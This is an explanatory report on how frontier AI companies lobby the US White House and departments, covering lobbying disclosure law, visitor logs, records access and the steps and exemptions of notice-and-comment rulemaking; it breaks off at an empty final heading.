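# How frontier AI developers lobby the US executive branch, and how that differs from agency rulemaking

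## How the federal government acts on AI

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. The federal government makes decisions that matter a great deal to them, including whether officials test a model before its public release, which foreigners may use it, and what the military buys. The companies try to influence these decisions partly through public channels, such as written comments on proposed regulations. They also direct a good deal of their lobbying to the president, the president's staff and the heads of departments.

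### Who decides

Congress makes the statutes. A bill becomes law if the House and Senate pass it and the president signs it, or if two-thirds of each chamber votes to override a veto. The president runs the executive branch, which carries out the statutes, and can tell departments how to use the powers Congress has given them but cannot give them new powers by decree.

The White House offices work closest to the president. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, manages the staff. The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, and the president's science adviser both contribute to AI policy. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget, reviews significant agency rules. Some influence in the White House is informal. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, was the White House "AI czar" until his time as a special government employee ran out, according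 to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* Special government employees work for the government temporarily or part-time, under looser ethics rules than regular staff.

President Donald Trump added another body in October 2026, days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies. Its name, given in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026), follows the administration's new preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and Wiles.

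The departments do most of the work, and for AI the Department of Commerce probably matters most. It controls exports of advanced chips and houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models under agreements with developers. Commerce announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in the spring of 2026, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, both buys models and assesses them. Under the 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, determines which models have strong enough hacking abilities to count as "covered frontier models". The order also gives the Treasury and Homeland Security a role in designing how the government deals with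 developers.

Congress set up independent agencies, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to operate at some distance from the president. The White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), President Joe Biden's main order on AI, excluded independent regulatory agencies from its definition of "agency." But the FTC's chairman also helps lead a White House task force, so it is unclear how much distance the agency still has from the president.

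Courts act last, and only if somebody sues. They can strike down a statute that violates the Constitution or an agency action that goes beyond the law. They are slow, so events can overtake a case. xAI and the Justice Department both challenged Colorado's 2024 AI law in court. The state replaced it with a milder law in May 2026, before any judge had ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

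### Five instruments

A **statute** is a law passed by Congress. Agencies and the Justice Department enforce it, and it remains in effect until Congress repeals it or a court strikes it down. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT's release in late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill. The 1,259-page bill enacted in December 2025 includes a title on AI and other emerging technologies.

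A **rule**, or regulation, is a binding requirement that an agency issues under a power Congress gave it. The agency enforces it, often with fines or by refusing licenses. The agency generally has to repeat the rulemaking process to undo a rule, though a court can also throw it out and Congress can override it. On 16 November 2026 Commerce issued an interim rule about a loophole in the chip controls through which Chinese AI developers had been renting computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Agencies can usually put an interim rule into force before taking comments, which makes it faster than an ordinary rule.

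An **executive order** is a written directive from the president to the executive branch. Presidents can issue or cancel one without a vote, and Trump rescinded Biden's 2023 order on his first day back in office. An order binds agencies, so it affects companies only through how the agencies then use their existing powers. For example, in September 2026 Trump told agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", but the law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the order puts no obligation on private parties, carries no penalty and does not change the legal definition of AI, which only Congress can do. Presidential memoranda work in much the same way. Trump used one in June 2026 to push the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, 2026).

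An **order or contract condition aimed at one company** requires only an official with the authority to impose it. That authority may come from a statute about something else, such as exports, or from the government's position as a buyer. On 12 June 2026, Commerce required Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026). Two weeks later, the administration let Anthropic share Mythos 5 with more than 100 approved companies but kept Fable 5 blocked without explaining why, according to The Next Web's *Silicon Valley backed Trump to kill AI regulation* (2026). The officials who impose such an order can lift all or part of it, and the company can ask a court to do so.

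A **voluntary commitment** is a published promise to the government that no statute or rule requires a company to keep. The current example is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. Nothing the White House had released by early October assigned any office to enforce it. Arnold & Porter thinks such commitments may still, over time, shape what the law counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed.

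### The developers and their quarrel

The companies usually listed as frontier AI developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and is run by Sam Altman; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and is run by Dario Amodei; Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, headed by Demis Hassabis; Mark Zuckerberg's Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Sources differ on xAI's name. Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) uses "SpaceXAI", and CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) uses "SpaceX". Microsoft also trains models. Nvidia, which sells the chips, attends the same meetings and signed the same Accord.

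These companies ask the federal government for different things. In June 2026 Amodei argued that the government should treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with technical tests and audits, and should block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls for "regulatory authority with teeth" but warns against powers that are too broad. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (June 2026) proposes making CAISI the government's main institution for frontier safety. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, OpenAI says that federal testers have expertise and access that no state can match.

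Both proposals involve federal review, but they differ in what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a line-by-line reading of OpenAI's text, concludes that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a deployment. Constantin (2026) reported more agreement in July, writing in *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* that Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all wanted a single body that could restrict access to models it judged too dangerous. Altman's memo may have gone further than his company's blueprint. But in November, Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues (2026) compared the companies' policy statements in *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* and found that OpenAI's did not address whether CAISI should have the power to halt a release.

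The same comparison puts Google somewhere in between. It wants developers to certify their own models to an industry-funded, government-supervised body before releasing a significantly more capable one. Microsoft's proposal to license both models and data centers looks strict, but it dates from 2023 and may no longer reflect what the company wants. Meta rejects review before release and says that even a month's delay could cause the country to lose its lead. It offers instead to give the government technical staff and partly trained models during training.

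The quarrel became very public in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace of development and Altman and Musk backed parts of his plan. Zuckerberg answered that laboratories already have enough commercial and legal reason to be careful, and said Meta had held back one of its agents for months without asking rivals to do the same. Expansión's *Trump rechaza la regulación internacional de la IA ante la ONU* (2026) describes a second dispute, which divides the companies differently. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft oppose broad limits on open models, whose weights anyone can download, because they think such limits would favor sellers of closed systems like OpenAI and Anthropic. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports another division at state level, with Anthropic at odds with the other large firms over a Massachusetts proposal for independent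 risk assessments every four months.

All of these are published positions. What a company asks for in a private meeting may be different, and outsiders can rarely check.

### Why so much runs through the White House

The United States has no comprehensive AI statute. On 2 December 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) described states moving ahead without one. Congress has tried to settle whether states may regulate AI at all, but has failed so far. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

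Federal action on AI is left to agencies and the president. Agencies could in principle write rules, but each rule needs a basis in statute, and Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation. According to the White House account reported in Stan (2026), *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, the Force gave itself 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology when it adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, and its members discussed no new laws or rules. The executive branch still has older powers, especially over exports and purchasing, and the president can steer the people who hold them. A company that wants a different outcome therefore has few people to persuade.

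This could change soon. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, and they take over in January. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects a push for laws on frontier models but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. A statute might also leave the executive branch in a central role. The FRONTIER Act, the leading House bill, would require incident reports and independent audits. As introduced, it would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a developer's work on a model by emergency order if the Secretary found an imminent catastrophic risk. That power would give companies another reason to maintain good relations with the Secretary.

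The main federal steps since 2023, with the instrument used for each, run as follows.

| Date | Step | Instrument | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Biden signs a broad order on AI safety | Executive order | White House |
| January 2025 | Trump rescinds it | Presidential action | Axios |
| July 2025 | Senate drops the moratorium on state AI laws | Failed legislation | Broadband Breakfast |
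| December 2025 | Defense bill with an AI title becomes law | Statute | Kraus |
| December 2025 | Trump tells the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws | Executive order | Broadband Breakfast |
| Early 2026 | Pentagon declares Anthropic a "supply chain risk" | Single-company decision | Axios |
| March 2026 | White House publishes a framework for legislation | Proposal to Congress | Broadband Breakfast |
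| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs an order on advanced models and cybersecurity | Executive order | White House |
| 12 June 2026 | Commerce restricts two Anthropic models | Single-company decision | Fudan University |
| 23 July 2026 | Two House members introduce the FRONTIER Act | Bill | Broadband Breakfast |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the Accord | Voluntary commitment | Arnold & Porter |
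| 16 November 2026 | Commerce acts on remote use of restricted chips | Interim rule | Lau and colleagues |
| 3 December 2026 | Officials and signers set dates for audits under the Accord | Voluntary commitment | CNA |

### What "lobbying directly" means

A company lobbies directly when someone speaking for it, such as a chief executive, staff member or hired lobbyist, takes its case to the officials who will make the decision, whether over lunch, by phone or by letter. Direct lobbying does not include buying advertisements to stir up voters or filing a comment that anyone can read. Federal law has its own definition of lobbying, which may exclude much of the contact that most people would call lobbying.

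In May 2026, Trump called off the signing of an AI order at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives had objected to it (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The June restrictions on Anthropic's models came after Amazon's chief executive had raised security concerns with the Treasury Secretary, so companies can approach officials about other companies' products as well as their own. Officials also initiate contact. In the spring of 2026, while the White House was still considering an order on vetting new models, its staff briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans.

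## What the law counts as lobbying and what it makes public

Outsiders know about those contacts mainly because journalists found out. The federal law on lobbying, the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, requires companies that employ lobbyists to register with Congress and report every quarter what they spent and which issues they raised, but it does not stop anyone from talking to an official. Congress explained in the act's first section, now in the U.S. Code, that the public should be aware of "the efforts of paid lobbyists" to influence Congress and the executive branch. This focus on paid lobbyists explains much of what the law misses, since chief executives often speak for AI companies at the White House.

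### The definitions

Under the act, a lobbying contact is an oral or written communication to a covered official, on behalf of a client, about legislation, federal policy, the running of a federal program or a nomination that needs Senate confirmation. A company whose own employees lobby for it counts as its own client. Federal policy includes rules and executive orders, and running a program includes negotiating contracts and licenses, so a conversation about a draft executive order or a Pentagon contract can count as a lobbying contact.

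Only some officials count as covered executive branch officials: the president, the vice president, everyone who works in the Executive Office of the President, officials on the Executive Schedule (the pay scale for cabinet secretaries and other senior appointees), generals and admirals, and lower-ranking appointees in confidential or policy-making jobs. Most career civil servants are not covered, even if they have relevant expertise or make important decisions.

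The act exempts nineteen kinds of communication, including speeches, articles, testimony to a congressional committee, requests for a meeting that make no attempt to influence the official, and anything a company has to hand over under a subpoena or a federal contract. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) mentions civil subpoenas that the Federal Trade Commission sent to Anthropic and OpenAI about safety incidents and privacy, and the companies' answers did not count as lobbying under this last exemption. Some of the act's exemptions make sense because the public can read the communication elsewhere, but others, such as the one for information that is illegal to disclose, leave no public record.

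A lobbyist is someone who is paid to represent a client, makes more than one lobbying contact, and spends at least 20 percent of their working time for that client on lobbying over three months. Preparation and background research count toward the 20 percent. For someone who works 40 hours a week for one client, the threshold is about 104 hours a quarter.

A company with even one such employee has to register within 45 days, unless it spends $16,000 or less on lobbying in the quarter. A lobbying firm is exempt for any client that pays it $3,500 or less. These thresholds, listed in the Clerk of the House's *Notices and Announcements*, have been in force since January 2025. Inside Political Law (2025) explains that the tests for who is a lobbyist, rather than these amounts, usually determine whether an organization must register.

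### Six conversations

If a chief executive phones the president to ask for changes to a draft executive order, the call is a lobbying contact. But the chief executive does not count as a lobbyist without spending those 104 hours on lobbying (more, for someone who works long weeks), and few would. The company therefore does not have to name its chief executive in its report, and it has to list only the agencies that its lobbyists contacted. If it uses the act's own accounting method, it should include the cost of the call in its total, but the report would show little else about the call. A company with no other lobbying staff would not have to register.

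The act works best when a staff lobbyist meets a White House science adviser, because the adviser works in the Executive Office of the President and the lobbyist almost certainly passes the 20 percent test. The company's report will give the lobbyist's name, the general subject and the office, but not the adviser's name.

When an official asks a company for specific information, a written reply that provides it is exempt, but the same answer by phone is not. If the written reply goes on to argue for a policy, that part probably loses the exemption. It can be unclear whether a question requests specific information or invites the company to argue its case, as when an official asks what a draft order would do to the company's release schedule.

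A comment that a company files in a rulemaking docket is also exempt, but anyone can read it. The company can also lobby on the same rule outside the docket. Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which covers April to June, lists "BIS-2025-0001", the docket number of the Biden administration's rule on exports of advanced AI chips. Its lobbyists were evidently working on the rule outside the docket, but a reader cannot tell which officials they approached about it or whether they wanted it stronger or weaker.

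An engineer who briefs the testers at CAISI usually makes no lobbying contact, because the testers are mostly technical staff, not political appointees. If a senior Commerce appointee sat in and the talk turned to policy, the briefing could count, but the engineer would still fall well short of the 20 percent threshold. Though this seems reasonable for a purely technical exchange, it means that much of the contact through which the government learns what a model can do is missing from the lobbying filings.

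The hardest case is an investor who sits on a presidential advisory council and calls the president, because the law's treatment of the call depends on the capacity in which the investor is speaking, and in practice only the two people on the phone would know that. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) lists the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on a White House AI advisory council, along with Meta's Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. The act exempts communications made in the course of serving on a federal advisory committee, and anything a public official does in an official capacity. A private call to help one of the investor's companies should not fit either exemption. It might still not be a lobbying contact, because an investor who speaks only for himself and is not paid to lobby has no client. A partner in a venture firm counts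 as the firm's employee, so a call on the firm's behalf would be a contact, but the 20 percent test probably keeps the partner's name out of the filings.

### What a quarterly report contains

Lobbying reports are due 20 days after the end of each quarter, according to the Public Affairs Council (2026), so a meeting on 1 July need not appear in any filing until 20 October. The reports covering the weeks before Trump signed his June 2026 order on advanced models were not due until 20 July.

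Each report gives a single dollar figure and has a page for each broad issue area, such as defense or energy. Every page lists specific issues, the bodies the lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. For lobbyists new to a client, it also gives their past government jobs. In its report for January to March, Anthropic (2026) added a lobbyist who had been a special assistant to the president and Senate liaison until January 2025, and another who had worked at the Pentagon until the same month.

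The level of detail depends on the filer. OpenAI's *Lobbying Report* (2026), filed on 20 January for the last quarter of 2025, describes all the activity on one page as "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright". It names the White House Office, the Commerce Department and the Labor Department. Anthropic's report for April to June names the White House Office, Commerce and the Treasury, and its page on the computer industry lists 25 issues, 14 of them bills. By the third quarter, OpenAI was contacting the White House, Commerce, the State Department and the Small Business Administration, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026).

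None of the three OpenAI and Anthropic reports described here lists Sam Altman or Dario Amodei as a lobbyist. OpenAI named four people and Anthropic seven, all of them policy staff. But the Revolving Door Project's *Sam Altman* records repeated direct dealings between Altman and the administration. For example, after Trump signed the June 2026 order, an OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that Altman would attend meetings with administration officials about AI. Nothing suggests that OpenAI broke the law by leaving Altman out, since a chief executive can see officials quite regularly and still spend less than 20 percent of their time lobbying.

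More surprisingly, Anthropic's reports for the first two quarters of 2026 don't name the Pentagon. The company was in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon in the first quarter over how the military could use its models. Its report for that quarter lists Pentagon procurement, "Supply Chain Risk" and "Acceptable Use Policy" as lobbying issues, but the only executive office it names is the White House Office. Anthropic surely communicated with the Pentagon in those months. Most likely, it did so through executives and lawyers rather than lobbyists, or the communications fell under the exemptions for legal proceedings and contracts. Either way, someone who relied on the filings would conclude that Anthropic raised the dispute with other parts of the government but not with the Pentagon.

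Anthropic's second-quarter report lists Commerce and the Treasury, which its first-quarter report did not. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) describes a scramble to negotiate after Commerce restricted the company's models in June. The form has no field for dates, so the report doesn't show whether the contacts were part of those negotiations. They could have taken place in April, about something else.

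Companies also do not have to disclose what they asked for. Anthropic's reports, for example, list the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill on chip exports, but not whether the company supported or opposed it. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told reporters that all the money is on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. The filings are not enough to confirm this. Anthropic, one of the three companies whose spending prompted the remark, publicly supports giving the federal government authority to block the release of dangerous models, which counts against his claim.

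A separate form covers political contributions, and takes in gifts to a president's inaugural committee or library foundation. The *LD-203*, as GAO's *2025 Lobbying Disclosure* calls the form, comes on top of the registration and the quarterly report. (GAO is the Government Accountability Office, which audits compliance with the act for Congress.)

### What the spending totals mean

Anthropic and OpenAI have each set a company record for lobbying spending in every quarter of 2026 so far. Anthropic spent $1.56 million between January and March, up from $360,000 in the same months of 2025, and OpenAI's spending rose from $560,000 to about $1 million (Axios, *AI+ Government*, 2026). Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter (Stan, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*, 2026), but Nvidia moved narrowly back ahead in the third. Fourth-quarter reports are due on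 20 January 2027.

| Quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Nvidia | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | $1.56 million | $1.02 million | Under $2 million | Anthropic; Revolving Door Project; UA.News |
| April to June | $1.97 million | $1.20 million | $1.25 million | Stan |
| July to September | $2.11 million | $1.53 million | $2.15 million | Infobae |

The older technology companies still spend more. Meta reported spending $7.1 million in the first quarter and just under $6 million in the second. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI between April and June, up from the 307 that Fortune (2026) reported for the previous quarter. Alphabet, Google's parent, had 111 of them.

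The three third-quarter figures in the table add up to $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, put the combined total at $7.5 million. Different accounting methods, which Infobae gives as the reason, cannot explain the gap, because the three reported figures have the same sum whatever method produced each one. OpenAI and Anthropic used the Lobbying Disclosure Act's definitions, while Nvidia used one from the tax code. The watchdog group may have added the fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. If so, it probably counted some money twice. According to the Public Affairs Council, a company must already include outside consultants' fees in its own total, along with staff pay, travel and part of its trade association dues. OpenAI paid four outside firms $330,000 in the first quarter, by the Revolving Door Project's figures, and the $1.02 million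 should already include that sum.

The accounting method matters when comparing companies. The tax code's definition of lobbying includes state legislation, which the Lobbying Disclosure Act leaves out. It also covers far fewer executive officials, mostly White House staff, cabinet members and their immediate deputies. So a meeting with a Commerce undersecretary about chip exports, which Nvidia has good reason to seek, might count toward Anthropic's total but not Nvidia's.

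These totals don't show how much each company spent on lobbying the executive branch, because each reports a single quarterly sum covering all its issues and everyone its lobbyists contacted. Lobbying firms don't have to break down their income by issue either, which complicated the ranking of firms by AI income in Bloomberg Government's *AI Lobbying Soars in Washington, Among Big Firms and Upstarts* (2025).

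The individual pages of a report help only a little in working out how lobbying effort was divided between Congress and the White House. Anthropic's second-quarter report has seven pages. Three, on health care, consumer safety and energy, list only the House and Senate. The other four, which include the longest ones, also list the White House Office. The many bill numbers don't show that most of the effort went to Congress, because lobbyists can discuss a bill with the White House and can easily add another bill to a list.

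The totals are also likely to understate lobbying of the president in particular. Lobbying budgets go largely to salaries and fees, and covering 535 members of Congress and their staffs takes many people many hours, while a phone call from a chief executive to the president costs almost nothing. A company could therefore shift all its lobbying from Congress to the president and report lower spending.

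### Visitor logs, presidential records and information requests

White House visitor logs are the obvious place to look for the names and dates that the quarterly reports leave out. The Secret Service keeps these records of the people it clears to enter. Barack Obama's administration began publishing most of them in 2009, Donald Trump's first administration stopped in 2017, and Joe Biden's resumed in 2021. Trump's second administration did not continue the practice. No statute requires a president to publish the logs.

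In *Judicial Watch v. Secret Service* (2013), the federal appeals court in Washington held that the public cannot use the Freedom of Information Act to obtain records of visits to the president or the president's closest staff. Another appeals court reached a similar result in 2020 over visitors to Mar-a-Lago, Trump's club in Florida. Altman attended a donors' dinner there in March 2025, according to the Revolving Door Project.

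Even full publication of White House visitor logs would leave a lot out. The logs that Obama and Biden released gave the visitor's name, the time and the person visited, who was sometimes just the aide who had booked the room. They did not give the subject of the meeting or include phone calls or meetings held elsewhere.

As Congress wrote the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the official records of the president and the president's staff belong to the nation, and the National Archives takes custody of them when the president leaves office. The public can start requesting them five years later, but the outgoing president can keep some categories, including confidential advice and trade secrets, closed for up to twelve years. Trump's current term ends in January 2029, so the public can request its records from January 2034 at the earliest, and restricted material could stay closed until January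 2041. The act doesn't require anyone to record a phone call. It tells presidents to document their decisions adequately, but courts have been very reluctant to enforce this. In 2019, for instance, the appeals court in Washington refused to intervene over claims that White House staff were using apps that delete messages after they are read.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Supreme Court explained in *Kissinger v. Reporters Committee* (1980) that the president's immediate staff and White House units whose only job is to advise the president do not count as agencies. The Act therefore does not apply to the White House Office, the only executive office that appears in all three of the OpenAI and Anthropic reports. The Office of Management and Budget and the White House science office are covered because they have duties beyond advising the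 president. OIRA also publishes a log of its meetings with outsiders about rules under review.

Requests for records work better at the departments. An email from Anthropic to the Commerce Department is an agency record, and Commerce has 20 working days to respond to a request for it, although agencies often take far longer. Commerce can withhold classified material and a company's confidential business information. Much of what a developer tells the government about an unreleased model would fall into one of those categories, but a plain request to lift an export restriction might not.

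It is unclear how this applies to the Super Intelligence Force. Its leaders run or help run agencies that have to answer information requests, so the public can probably obtain emails they exchange with AI companies as agency officials. The Force itself reports to Trump and Wiles. If a court decided that it exists only to advise the president, its files would stay closed until the 2030s.

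## Notice-and-comment rulemaking, step by step

When a federal agency makes a rule in the ordinary way, it has to publish its proposal, let anyone comment, and explain its decision well enough to satisfy a judge. These duties come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. Its section on rulemaking, reprinted in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*, is about a page long, and judges and presidents have added much of the detail since.

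### From a statute to a final rule

An agency can issue a rule only if a statute gives it power over the subject, and its proposal has to name that statute. Staff then draft the proposal, which can take years, and usually talk to the companies the rule would affect as they write. Anyone can petition an agency to issue, change or repeal a rule, but the agency can refuse.

Agencies send drafts of significant rules to OIRA for review under Executive Order 12866, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993. A rule can be significant if it would affect the economy by $100 million or more a year or if it raises new legal or policy issues, so a rule on AI can qualify even if its economic effect is small. OIRA's staff look at costs and benefits, collect objections from other departments and can return the draft to the agency. They normally review a rule before the agency publishes the proposal and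 again before it publishes the final version. In February 2025, President Trump extended the review to independent agencies such as the FTC.

The agency publishes its proposal in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Anyone can then comment, including foreign companies and people with no stake in the matter. Most agencies post the comments in an online docket. A company can keep trade secrets out of the docket by filing a confidential version alongside a public one.

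Courts require the agency to answer every significant comment, meaning one that would give it a reason to change the rule if the point were correct. Comments are not votes, and ten thousand identical letters may count for less than one good set of data. The agency can also answer a comment at length and leave the rule unchanged, which happens often, according to research reviewed in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). If commenters could not have foreseen a change from the proposal to the final rule, a court may require the agency to take comments again, which limits what a company can win by lobbying late.

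The agency publishes the final rule with an explanation and its replies to public comments. The Administrative Procedure Act requires only a "concise general statement" of the rule's basis and purpose, but agencies write with court review in mind, and some of these statements run to hundreds of pages. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the agency also sends the rule to Congress, which can cancel it by passing a resolution that the president signs.

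| Step | Usual time | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Months to several years | Little, apart from an entry in the government's agenda of planned rules |
| OIRA review of the proposal | Up to 90 days, with possible extensions | The fact of the review and a log of outside meetings |
| Comment period | 30 to 60 days | The proposal and most of the comments |
| Revision and replies | Often a year or more | Little until publication |
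| OIRA review of the final rule | Up to 90 days, with possible extensions | The fact of the review and a log of outside meetings |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | At least 30 days, or 60 for the costliest rules | The final text, with the agency's replies |
| Court challenge | One to three years | Court filings and the ruling |

GAO studied 16 rules in 2009 and found that they had taken about four years on average, with one taking almost fourteen. A president who wants a major AI rule in force before the end of a term would have to start almost immediately.

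### What a court can check

A company or advocacy group that a rule harms can sue, and the judge will usually ask whether the agency gave good reasons. The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The Reagan administration had repealed a requirement that new cars have either airbags or automatic seat belts, mainly because it doubted that the belts would do much good. The Supreme Court held that the repeal was arbitrary because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone. An agency has to consider the relevant evidence, address the important aspects of the problem and explain how its conclusion follows.

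*State Farm* applies to repeals as well as new rules. Agencies can and often do change course after an election, but they need reasons that hold up on the public record. So even if a chief executive persuades a cabinet secretary in private, the secretary's staff still have to build a case that a judge will accept.

The judge will also ask whether Congress gave the agency the power it used. For forty years, courts accepted any reasonable agency reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended this in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They can still give weight to an agency's expertise, and Congress can still explicitly give an agency discretion.

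*Loper Bright* matters for AI because an agency that wanted to regulate frontier models would have to rely on older laws about, say, deceptive business practices or defense production. Since 2024, the agency has needed the best argument that the old law covers the new technology, not just a reasonable one, and it cannot know whether it has the best argument until a court rules, perhaps years later. Officials who foresee such a fight have an incentive to use agreements, contracts and informal pressure instead, which need less legal authority. The ruling may therefore have pushed some AI policy toward channels where companies deal with officials directly, though it is hard to separate its effect from the administration's dislike of AI rules.

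### Rules that skip the procedure

An agency can skip public comment for "good cause" if it finds that taking comments would be impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, and gives its reasons in the rule (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Emergencies and trivial corrections are the usual examples, and courts read the exception narrowly.

Rules about military or foreign affairs functions are exempt without such a finding. In 1973 ACUS, the federal body that advises agencies on procedure, thought this exemption was too broad and urged agencies to take comments on such rules anyway wherever appropriate. The act also exempts matters relating to government contracts. A separate statute requires public comment on many general purchasing regulations, but not on the terms of individual contracts. The Pentagon can therefore negotiate with an AI company over what its models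 may do without public comment.

Guidance documents, in which an agency explains how it reads the law or plans to use its discretion, are also exempt from notice and comment. Guidance is not supposed to be legally binding, and courts sometimes throw out guidance that works like a rule. But a company that depends on an agency's goodwill will usually follow the agency's guidance anyway.

Export controls have the widest exemption, and it matters most for AI because Commerce's binding rules on advanced chips are export controls. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts them from the act's requirements on notice, comments and delayed effect, and from its provisions on judicial review, with narrow exceptions, mainly for penalty cases. A history from the National Academies Press traces the exemption from judicial review to the export law of 1979.

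A company that dislikes an export rule therefore can't ask a judge to apply the *State Farm* test. It can argue that the rule violates the Constitution or that Commerce plainly exceeded its powers, but these claims are hard to win. These limits give companies more reason to settle matters with officials. Commerce does often invite comments on export rules, usually after they have taken effect, and it sends significant rules to OIRA.

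### Where private contact enters

The Administrative Procedure Act does not stop a company from meeting officials before they publish a proposal. This is probably the best time to lobby, since the agency has not yet defended a position in public and has fewer people to answer to if it changes its mind. The public may later see the result without knowing whose idea it was.

Outside contact becomes more visible at the OIRA stage. Under Clinton's order, only OIRA's head or a chosen deputy can discuss a draft under review with outsiders, and OIRA has to invite the agency to any meeting. OIRA publishes a log of each meeting's date, attendees and subject, along with any documents the visitors hand over. Anyone can ask for a meeting, and both companies and advocacy groups do.

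The log covers only OIRA's own contacts, so it leaves out a call to the president's chief of staff, the National Security Council or the Secretary of Commerce about the same draft. The order adds a safeguard for the few rules on which a dispute between OIRA and an agency goes up to the president. Outsiders who approach White House advisers about such a dispute must do so in writing, and the advisers must send the letters to the agency's docket.

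Once a proposal is out, private conversations about it become *ex parte* contacts, and the law on them comes largely from two cases in the federal appeals court in Washington. In one of them, *Home Box Office v. FCC* (1977), the Federal Communications Commission was deciding which films and sports events pay television could show. After the public part of the proceeding ended, broadcasters met commission staff privately about 18 times and cable companies about nine times, while the public interest groups in the case never did. The court said officials should refuse to discuss a proposal privately after it appears. If a discussion happens anyway, they should put any document, or a summary of the conversation, in the public file. Earlier contacts could generally stay private unless the agency relied on what it had learned from them.

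Other judges on the same court thought this went too far, and the court took a more relaxed view in *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981). After the comment period closed on a rule limiting sulfur dioxide from new coal-fired power plants, officials at the Environmental Protection Agency met with coal companies, President Jimmy Carter and his staff, and the Senate majority leader, who came from a coal state. An environmental group argued that this late lobbying had weakened the rule. The court upheld the rule and found no general ban on private contact when an agency makes broad policy, although the Clean Air Act did require the agency to put important documents and conversations in its docket.

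The court held that the agency did not have to publish a summary of Carter's own meeting. The judges reasoned that a president is responsible for the whole executive branch and has to be able to talk to its officials privately about policy. The rule still had to rest on evidence in the public record. The judges mentioned possible exceptions, including statutes that require an agency to publish the information behind a rule, and proceedings that decide the rights of particular parties instead of setting general policy. They also admitted that undisclosed "Presidential prodding" could lead to a different rule from the one the agency would otherwise have written.

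If an AI company persuades the president, and the president persuades an agency head, the docket may contain no record of either conversation. *Costle* protects discussions inside the government, but it does not clearly settle whether that protection applies when the president is simply passing on a company's request. A challenger would also struggle to prove that this had happened. Some agencies have adopted stricter rules. The FCC, for example, lets outsiders lobby on most pending rules but requires them to file a summary of each conversation.

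### The 2024 proposal on large training runs

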